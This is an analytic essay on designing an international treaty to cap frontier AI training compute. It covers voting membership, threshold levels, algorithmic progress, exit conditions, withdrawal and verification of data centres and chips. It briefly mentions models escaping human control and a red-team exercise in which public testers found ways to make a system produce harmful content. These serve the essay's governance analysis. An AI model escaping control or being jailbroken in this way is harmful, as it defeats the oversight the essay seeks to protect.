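Governments could combine some of these ideas. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a way to encrypt a finished model so that several parties must agree before anyone can release it. If chip licences worked in the same way, each could require an American and a Chinese signature, so neither government could override the other's refusal. But such a licence limits everything a chip does, including running existing models to answer users' questions. If the two governments stopped cooperating, chips in hospitals and banks, as well as AI companies, would gradually use up their licences and shut down.

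## Which states should have a vote?

Any limit on AI training needs the agreement of the United States and China, because either could defeat it by staying out. Proposals differ on who should vote. Scher and colleagues would start with those two countries and perhaps add others later. Belfield would start with the United States and its allies and probably leave China out. Some researchers want middle powers, such as Canada, France and South Korea, to act without waiting for the United States or China. A body under the United Nations would give every member a say. A small group could probably agree faster, but most countries would have to obey rules they had no part in making.

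### The two leaders first

Scher and colleagues would encourage other countries to join by offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a government still refused, they would turn to economic sanctions. In a post about countries that stay out, MIRI adds a ban on importing those countries' AI services, so that their companies could not undercut members' companies by skipping safety measures.

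After the two leaders, the biggest threat to the limit would be a third country with many advanced chips, and MIRI considers it vital that such countries join. A country with few chips could still threaten the limit by taking in researchers who wanted to continue banned work. MIRI thinks such a country would need many years to find algorithms good enough to make up for its lack of chips. This may be too optimistic, because if the compute needed for a given model kept falling by a factor of three each year, after four years one chip could do what now takes 81 chips. But that rate reflects the work of a worldwide industry, and a few researchers in one isolated country would probably be much slower.

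The main reason to start small is that time may be short. An essay in Persuasion warns that within a few years, building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may take so few resources that nobody could monitor it. It recommends that the United States ban superintelligence at home and work with other countries on an international prohibition. An American ban might persuade other governments that the United States was serious, but they would still have to agree on who votes.

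A council of two would have little legitimacy. Pakistan objected in 2004 that the Security Council's fifteen members could not legislate for the world, and two states would have a weaker claim to do so. Joining this agreement would formally be voluntary, whereas the Security Council's orders bind everyone. But a government that will face sanctions and lose access to chips if it refuses doesn't have much of a choice.

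### The allies that make the chips

Belfield proposes four institutions that build on one another:

- Domestic regulation: each government requires risk assessments, and eventually permission, for frontier training runs.
- An International AI Agency: it sets common safeguards and checks whether governments apply them.
- A Secure Chips Agreement: members sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards.
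- An allied partnership: the United States, its allies and leading companies pay for frontier training runs together.

The chips agreement would need only five active members, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because their companies control the key steps of production. Other countries would have a reason to comply because stockpiling chips is of little use when newer ones overtake them within a few years or even months. A country that lost access to new chips would fall behind without anyone having to enter its territory, and could regain access by meeting the standards. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is advanced enough for the agreement to cover, so few ordinary buyers would notice it.

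Belfield thinks that China would probably stay outside the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American export controls and Western fears of espionage. He argues that his agreement would still treat China better than the controls in force when he wrote in 2024, since China could gain access to the best chips by accepting safeguards. That offer may not tempt China much now since, according to Bessent, it has ordered few of the American chips it can already buy.

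China could easily defeat a cap that only the allies adopted. Its developers are months behind American companies and could keep training while those companies waited. The plan makes more sense as a way to control who trains frontier models than as a limit on how large those models get, because the allies would keep training them.

Belfield models the allied partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and allies belong to one of three tiers. Countries in a higher tier pay more, and their companies can bid for more of the work. He compares the partnership with private and purely national projects on seven criteria, and ranks it best on five, including safety and legitimacy, but worst on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. His legitimacy ranking depends on the members being democracies, which makes the project answerable to their voters but not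 to people in India or Brazil.

Belfield also suggests that if the United States shut the allies out, they could combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making with British and Canadian researchers to build a rival project. He doubts that they would, because the East Asian countries rely on American protection against China.

### Taiwan and the other suppliers

The supplier states could each weaken a limit by selling to countries outside it, but some could do more damage than others. According to MIRI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, in only a couple of plants. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. Japanese companies supply specialised materials and equipment. If Taiwan stayed out,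 another country outside the agreement could buy finished chips immediately. If the Netherlands stayed out, the effect would be slower, because a country that bought the machines would still have to learn to make chips with them.

Chip-producing countries have a good claim to a vote, since the limit could not work without them and would reduce their exports. Scher and colleagues say that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join their proposed Executive Council. The nuclear agency's board and the chemical weapons council set a precedent by favouring countries with advanced industries. China would probably object that reserving seats for chip producers mostly gives more votes to America's friends. Agreement would also be harder if every new member received a veto, as the MIRI draft implies.

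Taiwan is the most difficult case. China claims the island as its territory, most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it has no seat at the United Nations. Scher and colleagues suggest following Taiwan's approach to nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has repeatedly said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. For AI, Taiwan could declare that it accepts the limit and let inspectors into its chip plants and data centres, so China would not have to recognise a Taiwanese signature.

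The MIRI draft would need some changes for this to work, and even then Taiwan would have duties but no vote. Article I allows only parties to own or operate chip factories that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision, and it denies non-parties access to them. Read literally, that would exclude Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, so the draft would need an explicit exception. Taiwan's government would also surely resist having the draft's Chinese inspectors in its data centres, but it might accept international staff from other countries.

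### Middle powers on their own

Some plans would have middle powers act before the leading AI states do, either by building a frontier model or by using trade to force a halt.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries with strong AI resources but too little scale to compete alone, train frontier models together. It warns that these countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose owners could cut off their access, or go without and fall behind. It cites the nuclear physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

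The plan relies on pooling compute, researchers and data, and compute is the weakest of the three. According to the blueprint, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 H100-equivalents between them in October 2025, while China had 231,000 and the United States 1,079,000. Europe plans five large centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would help a lot. But the blueprint projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and a leading cluster will cost more than $20 billion. Brookings doubts that any coalition of middle powers could match American spending. It reports that five US companies expect to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI.

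The coalition looks stronger on researchers. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This overstates how many the coalition has, because it includes people born in Canada or France who now work in California. Abecassis and colleagues expect high salaries and an ethical mission to draw many of them home.

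Abecassis and colleagues argue that a coalition with its own frontier model would help make the rules for AI instead of accepting other people's. They may be right, but the plan could also make a cap harder to agree on, because it would give another group of governments an expensive project to protect. Abecassis and colleagues also acknowledge, in a note in the blueprint, that sufficient compute means, in practice, American-produced chips. The coalition would therefore depend on a rival, the United States, which could slow the project by refusing to sell them.

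Other researchers have drafted an agreement under which middle powers would try to stop superintelligence everywhere, including in the United States and China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, the penalties would rise in steps from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would claim a right of self-defence. All members would apply each penalty together so that none faced retaliation alone.

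This agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The European Union and India together would probably barely meet both thresholds. The drafters hope that growing trade pressure would eventually lead one superpower to join, which would leave the other badly isolated.

The coalition would have real leverage if the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan took part, because they could disrupt the supply of new chips. Without them, its main threat would be to stop buying American and Chinese AI, which would hurt its own companies too. The United States could also pressure members one at a time, and several rely on it for defence. Either superpower could defeat the limit by accepting the economic losses and continuing to train. It would be most likely to do so if it thought superintelligence was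 only a few years away, which is when the limit would matter most.

### A universal body and China's alternative

A universal body would have the strongest claim to legitimacy, and Secretary-General Guterres already wants governments to agree on common rules through the UN. Many developing countries would have no vote under the other plans, although they would face the same risks and might lose access to useful technology.

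If each state had one vote, the United States and China would have two of the 193 votes. Neither is likely to let the other 191 states decide how its companies may train models, and either could make the limit useless by refusing to join. The other members might not want a strict limit either, since many of them are asking for more compute. Taiwan, the main producer of AI chips, would have no seat in a UN body, so the body would need a special arrangement with it.

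China first proposed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, as reported in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai and be independent of the UN, though the agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing.

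The founding members are China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to the news site Arab48. The United States and the Netherlands are not among them. The agreement's stated aims are cooperation, global governance and the "healthy and orderly development" of AI. Xinhua's report does not mention a limit on training, a voting rule or an effective date.

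The organisation could give developing countries a larger role in AI policy, and it could give China a group of governments that might support its positions elsewhere. But its present members could not impose an effective cap, because companies in the United States would be free to exceed it and most of the chip supply chain lies outside the founding countries. China might also be reluctant to let the other 28 members restrict its developers.

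### One laboratory exempt from the cap

Some proposals would allow only a single international laboratory to do large training runs. The best known is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Scholefield and colleagues describe a version in which only MAGIC could train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft would ban all training.

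Such a laboratory would remove the pressure to race, because it would have no lawful competitor. It could take its time over safety research and share the benefits among its members. It would also make a vote far more valuable, because members would decide what the world's most capable AI should do and who could use it, as well as how much compute others could have. A country without a vote would have good reason to fear the laboratory, and a powerful country might build its own in secret.

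The main objection is that the exemption recreates the danger. If nobody knows how to control a model above the cap, an international staff doesn't either, and ownership by many governments doesn't make an escaped model any safer. If the laboratory can train such models safely, other governments will ask why they can't do the same for their own important projects. Supporters could answer that one careful developer is safer than several hurried ones. That is a good argument if the danger comes mainly from haste or misuse, but a poor one if the training methods are unsafe.

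Tolga Bilge's proposal for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory partly meets the objection by capping the laboratory's own training runs at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Only the laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would wait until researchers have learned how to make advanced AI safe. They suggest that a globally monitored development project could then be one of the conditions for ending their proposed halt.

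### Few members or broad consent

A small group of states can sometimes agree on limits without the consent of others. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, agreeing to cut their long-range nuclear forces without needing the consent of Britain, France or China, whose arsenals were tiny by comparison. The talks still took nine years, on and off. The Soviet Union then broke up, leaving some of its weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and all three had to join before the treaty could take effect in 1994. A treaty between two countries works only while those two control nearly everything it limits. The United States and China roughly meet that condition for AI compute now, but their share could fall if other countries build the data centres they are planning.

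The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered non-nuclear states help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Broad consent probably made it easier to treat a new nuclear weapons programme as a breach of a common rule, and not just as a threat to the great powers. But although the treaty took effect in 1970, China and France, both nuclear powers, did not join until 1992. Countries could not wait 22 years for an important AI developer to join a compute limit.

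If speed matters most, the United States and China probably have to start the arrangement. They could still give other countries a reason to trust it by stating in the original text how a state can gain a vote. For example, a state might automatically join the council once it had a certain share of the world's compute or produced an essential part of the chips. Neither founder would like giving up its power to keep others out. But they would need the chip producers' cooperation from the start, so the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could insist on such a rule before agreeing to stop selling.

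## Where would the limit be set, who could change it and when would it end?

The main proposals would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, so the loosest limit is a thousand times higher than the strictest. Better algorithms would make any of these limits outdated within a few years. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block a lower limit and keep the existing one in force for as long as it liked.

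### The proposed numbers

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined eight proposals for enforcing or verifying limits on AI and found a compute threshold in only four. The table shows those four and an older proposal, *Taking control* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. It compares each ban's threshold with the compute used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The last column shows how many H100s it would take to reach the threshold in 100 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed.

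| Proposal | Prohibition threshold (FLOP) | Lower threshold (FLOP) | Grok 4 compared with the ban | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴; 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²², approval and monitoring | 500 times the limit | 120 |
| *Taking control* | 10²⁴ | No figure; developers must show evidence of safety | 500 times the limit | 120 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵, perhaps only for closer scrutiny | – | 50 times the limit | 1,200 |
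| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵, licence | Half the limit | 120,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷, including compute spent on use | 10²⁵, reporting | Half the limit | 120,000 |

The figures for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues, come from Koopmanschap and Barten. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ only as an example of an "initial ceiling" that triggers more scrutiny, but Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would limit all the compute behind a model's output, including what the model uses while it runs, not just training compute. It would also cap a model's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten describe Aguirre's lower threshold as a licensing rule, but the provision requires developers to report their compute. The two rules could apply together.

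A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have forbidden between 50 and 100 of the models that existed in mid-2025, by Scher and colleagues' count, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using these models but couldn't train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. A ban at 10²⁵ would have allowed both of those models but not Grok 4, and a ban at 10²⁷ would have allowed all three. Models released after Grok 4 have probably used more compute, though their developers rarely publish the figures.

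MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that its limit is low because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or a model that could do AI research by itself. Scaling laws predict how a model's errors in guessing the next piece of text will fall as compute grows, assuming that algorithms and data stay the same. But nobody can reliably translate that error rate into what the model will be able to do. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff, when the driver ought to brake hard. The ban would affect many more developers than the few largest companies, because a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about a million dollars.

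People already use models every day that were trained with hundreds of times more compute than the limit allows, and MIRI itself doesn't think those models are dangerous in the relevant sense, so an obvious objection is that the limit is too low. MIRI answers partly that an agreement would take one or two years to come into effect, and by then a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a better model. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, two years of progress would make such a run equivalent to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, still far below Grok 4, so most of the margin is there as a precaution. MIRI thinks the best current models may be close to automating AI research, and a government that disagreed would probably want a higher limit. A government that worried mainly about unemployment might want an even lower one, since small improvements in AI could eliminate jobs long before anyone built a superintelligence.

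### How long a number lasts

The MIRI draft's allowance of 16 unsupervised H100s rests on a short calculation. An H100's 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic doubles in 8-bit, a less precise format that developers can also use for training. Training never runs at full speed, so Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation. Sixteen chips then perform

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

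At that rate they would take about 7.3 days to reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. A run the size of Grok 4 would take them about a thousand years. But a developer with 390 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, so the draft has to limit clusters as well as training runs.

The second calculation is less reassuring. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then in three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 27 times as much compute (3 × 3 × 3), or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to train today. The threefold rate may be too low. MIRI wrote in November 2025 that newer data seemed to show a much faster trend, and an estimate from that December was sixfold a year. The table shows how much compute a developer would need today to match a 10²⁴ FLOP run carried out in later years.

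| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |

A developer that stayed within the limit could match Grok 4 in about three and a half years at the faster rate, or in five to six years at the slower one.

To hold capabilities at their present level, governments would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years at the slower rate, or to 4.6 × 10²¹ at the faster one. Sixteen H100s can do that much training in 27 days or three and a half days, respectively. The limit on unsupervised chips would therefore have to fall too, which would bring many more people under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten add that chips are getting faster and developers are learning to train over slower connections, so the same compute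 fits into smaller and more scattered facilities.

These rates come from years when companies could research whatever they liked. Testing new ideas takes compute, so progress would probably be slower under a limit, especially if governments also restricted research, as they would under the MIRI draft. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) projects that by 2028 the median innovation among those needing significant compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. If so, a ban at that level would still allow roughly half of them, and the cap alone would slow but not stop the progress that makes it obsolete.

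### Is compute still a good stand-in for capability?

The case for a compute threshold assumes that a model's abilities depend mostly on the compute used to train it. Three developments have weakened that connection.

One is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, for example to mathematical problems that a computer can check. A fairly small amount of this training can teach a model to reason through a problem at length before it answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that such training can improve performance significantly with very little compute. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a newer method gives a model feedback on each piece of its answer instead of one verdict at the end, and reaches the same level of reasoning with 10 to 100 times less compute. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning towards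 its limits. But if those savings hold for large models, the 10²³ FLOP that it allows for further training of an old model could do what used to take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers can also spend more compute when people use a model. The model can then try a problem many times and pick the best answer, or work on it for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts. The second model would be just inside the MIRI limit. None of the existing compute thresholds the paper reviews, including the European Union's, puts any obligation on this kind of use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that an invention that made much better use of the compute spent while a model is in use would be a major risk to their agreement.

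The last is distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained on the answers of a stronger "teacher". *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports the results of two companies that compared this with reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 71.55 across its tests, against 58.45 for the model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The scores at the French company Mistral were much closer, at 60.71 against 58.91. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run covers only processes that adjust a model's parameters, so the compute a teacher uses to write examples for its student would apparently not count. The EU's rules do count it, and negotiators could fix the omission by copying them.

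Distillation is probably the least serious of these problems for a ban on frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it needs a stronger model to begin with, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier. It does spread existing abilities, which matters a great deal to a government that wants to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists, but less to one that mainly wants to prevent the first superintelligence. Extra compute at the time of use is harder to deal with, because it could make an approved model more capable after inspection.

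Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms, but reply that capability tests come too late to replace them. Developers can estimate a run's compute before it starts, so they are unlikely to cross the limit by accident, and inspectors can check the figure by monitoring the chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls thresholds imperfect but among the best available ways to find models that may be high-risk and deserve more scrutiny. Even *Beyond Training* would keep them for that purpose.

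This is a strong defense of a threshold that triggers tests, because testers can clear a harmless model that exceeds it. It is a weaker defense of a ban, which would stop the harmless model and do nothing about a dangerous one that used less compute. A ban could still be better than no limit, but it would need a wide margin for error and rules about how people use models. Aguirre's cap on the compute used for each output is an attempt at such a rule. That compute is probably much harder to check than the size of a training run, since a company may produce millions of answers a day.

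### Who could move the limit

Every proposal assumes its threshold will change. *Keep the Future Human* calls its caps "adjustable as appropriate". Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that meets regularly, with regulators who can act quickly on its advice. They also suggest keeping a substantial safety margin because the tests the panel would rely on are imprecise.

The MIRI draft is more specific about emergencies. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General of the technical body can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China can make the change lapse by withholding approval, and either may be able to veto it sooner.

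Suppose inspectors find a new method that makes a run of 10²³ FLOP as productive as one of 10²⁴, and the Director-General lowers the limit to match. An American company planning a larger run would have to stop. If the US government did nothing for thirty days, the old limit would return and the company could go ahead. The procedure would give the two governments a month to talk, which could be valuable after an accident, but it couldn't keep the limit up to date if either objected.

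Negotiators could reverse the default, so that a lower limit stayed in force unless both governments voted to remove it. One government could then keep a limit that the other considered excessive, and an overcautious Director-General could do real economic damage with only one government's support. Few governments would like that risk, but they might accept it for a fixed period longer than thirty days, such as a year.

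The draft is less clear about ordinary changes. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" them, which suggests that the Council must agree. Under Articles IV and XIV, the technical body may make them itself, subject to a veto. On the second reading, a routine change would remain in force if both governments stayed silent, whereas an emergency change would lapse. Article III also lets the Director-General make "changes", without requiring them to be stricter. The Director-General could therefore in principle raise a limit in an emergency, perhaps because a government needed a better model to defend itself against an attack.

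The technical body would test the models that developers trained with its approval to learn when to change a threshold. Scher and colleagues also want it to watch for new ways of making existing models more capable, such as better prompts (the instructions that users type). The draft's restrictions on methods don't cover prompting because prompting doesn't change a model's parameters. Such a discovery could improve thousands of existing copies of a model overnight, and lowering the limit on training would come too late to affect them.

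### When the limit would end

Treaties rarely specify what would have to happen before their restrictions could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none contained conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse once its purpose was achieved. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. Arms control treaties could work without such conditions because hardly anyone expected nuclear weapons to become safe, but most supporters of a limit on AI hope to lift it one day.

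Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps training compute, and imagines governments raising the cap in steps. Using his own judgement, he grades seven possible conditions for raising it by four criteria. The most important, in his view, is how accurately a condition tracks whether the danger has passed. The others, in descending order of importance, are how much freedom it leaves each member, whether governments can agree on whether it has been met, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar.

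| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom of members | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the agreement | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
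| Enough progress on safety and resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members set the condition later | – | – | High | Medium |

The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems generous. As Finke himself says, a period without incidents under the limit would not show that larger models were safe, and anyone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause one.

Progress on safety is the only condition he grades high for accuracy, but it is hard to define. He describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content. None succeeded in all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found methods that worked in all ten. If a treaty had used the first result as its condition, governments would have raised the limit too early. Governments could instead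 ask a council of experts whether AI had become safe enough, but they might disagree with its answer, or care more about unemployment than about the risks the experts had studied.

Finke therefore recommends setting the agreement's end date first and the conditions for raising the limit later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. Finke takes the idea from the ozone treaties, in which governments first promised to do research and set limits afterwards. For AI, he would set the limit first because he thinks the technology is developing too fast to leave unrestricted in the meantime.

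This plan would be easier to sign than a permanent limit, since each government would know that it could get out. But the limit would end if members failed to agree, so a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition and wait. Its companies could spend the five years building data centres, and by then a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP does today, even at the slower rate of progress. If the limit then disappeared all at once, models might improve very suddenly. Raising the cap in small steps would help, but the agreement would have to last more than five years.

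The MIRI draft has the opposite default. Article XV gives it unlimited duration, and the limit could be raised permanently only if both the United States and China at least acquiesced. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a long record of success in alignment research, a consensus among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They say that leaders may also want to add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. These suggestions appear in the paper that accompanies the draft, but Article XV contains none of them. Either government could decide, without giving a reason, that the world had not met the conditions.

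Some researchers who would rather slow and control the race than halt it completely object that the draft has no exit plan. They would let developers build gradually more capable models, as long as people could still control them, and use those models to speed up safety research. They argue that a long halt would deny researchers this help, and that the agreement might collapse before the safety research was finished. Defenders of the draft reply that the Council can approve larger runs once developers produce good evidence that the runs are safe, and that officials at the time will know much better what evidence to require.

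The defenders are right that the Council would have the power to lift the limit. The draft also lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations from the ban, subject to a veto, so researchers could sometimes go above 10²⁴ FLOP. The main disagreement is over whether AI can do the hard parts of safety research before it becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept that a careful plan to use AI this way might work, but call it an irresponsible gamble because early systems might not be capable or trustworthy enough. They concede that a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially. But nobody knows how hard the alignment problem is, so they say five years might not be enough and governments should prepare for a long halt. Leaders could still end the halt sooner, though only if Washington and Beijing both thought it had gone on long enough.

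### Leaving early

Both plans let a member leave while the limit is still in force if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Arms control treaties have used this wording for decades. The United States invoked it to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea invoked it to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Many governments still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal, but their refusal didn't stop its weapons programme.

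Finke would let members withdraw on four months' notice, in case a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match them and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members who gave notice when construction began could be free to respond by the time it finished. If no outsider could realistically catch up, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

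The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This would prevent a government from leaving in order to race. It would also make withdrawal useless in the situation that worries Finke, because a country that feared an outsider would have to give up its own clusters and chipmaking equipment first. An American president seems unlikely to dismantle most of the world's AI computing capacity to leave an agreement lawfully when he could break it and keep the chips.

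Scher and colleagues recognise that a written clause may not stop a determined government from leaving, and mention two stronger options, neither of which is in the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either one permanently shut down the other's chips. Or members could put their most important clusters in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left. A member that left would lose much more under either arrangement, but a rival or host government would also gain power over hospitals, banks and anyone else who relied on those chips.

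## How would breaches be found, and who could act on them?

A government could stay in the agreement and secretly train a forbidden model, and the other members would have to find out in time to stop it. Inspectors could do most of the checking at large, known data centres with today's methods, but small undeclared sites would be much harder to find. If a breach were found, the MIRI draft would require the United States and China to agree on any formal penalty, but it would let any member use force on its own judgement. Much of the force it permits is probably illegal under the UN Charter.

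### Declared data centres and new chips

The MIRI draft gives members 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities declared to the technical body. Members must also submit a register of the chips, with locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners keep their chips, though a small company may have to house them in someone else's data centre and use them remotely. Moving a chip requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

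Inspectors then have to check what the chips are doing. They can install cameras, measure the site's power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. They can also slow the connections between groups of chips. This would hamper large training runs, in which chips constantly exchange updates to the model, but leave ordinary use mostly unaffected, because chips that answer users' questions exchange very little. If none of this gives enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off.

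Other industries are already supervised this closely. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear sites, and that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. But the IAEA covers only a little over 700 facilities, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres of all kinds that draw enough power for about 100 H100s. Inspectors could not be stationed at all of them, which is why the draft requires owners to consolidate small clusters.

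New chips are easier to follow because few factories make them. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Under the draft, a factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The Executive Council may also cap yearly production, so that no member can stockpile chips and then leave.

### Undeclared sites and secret research

Finding undeclared chips is the weakest part of verification, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent. It looked for large sites using public sources, so intelligence agencies can probably do better.

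Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. It missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study cannot show how small a site inspectors could find. They also think nobody could rule out that a state had hidden a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

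A loose limit on training compute is much easier to verify than a strict one, which affects which limit a government can safely sign. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, but would take more than three years to reach a ban at 10²⁷. Negotiators left underground explosions out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 because they were hard to detect. Similarly, an AI limit loose enough to verify easily would permit models trained with more compute than Grok 4, which would defeat the purpose for anyone who thinks such models are close to dangerous.

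Governments would fill some of the gap with their own intelligence services. The draft borrows its rules for this from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which let each side watch the other by satellite and similar means and barred both from interfering with that monitoring or deliberately concealing their activities. The draft also encourages members to look for dangerous projects in non-party states, but does not require them to. Members' intelligence has worked for the IAEA, which used it to investigate undeclared nuclear activities in Iran and North Korea.

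A ban on research is harder to check, because a few people can do a lot of it without many chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on banned topics, and the researcher's own government could watch. They would also track where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Even so, Scher (2025) called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty.

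The draft also protects whistleblowers. Members may not punish them, contracts that forbid them to speak have no force, and other members must offer them and their families asylum. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has nothing similar, so a nuclear scientist who informs on his government depends on that government's own laws for protection. The draft's protections would help most where employees can already speak fairly freely, and asylum is of little use to someone who can't leave the country.

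### How soon would better tools be ready?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal verification methods were not yet technically possible, but that governments could often make up for this by giving inspectors more access. Later reviews broadly agree, though they differ on how long the better methods will take to develop and how much they matter.

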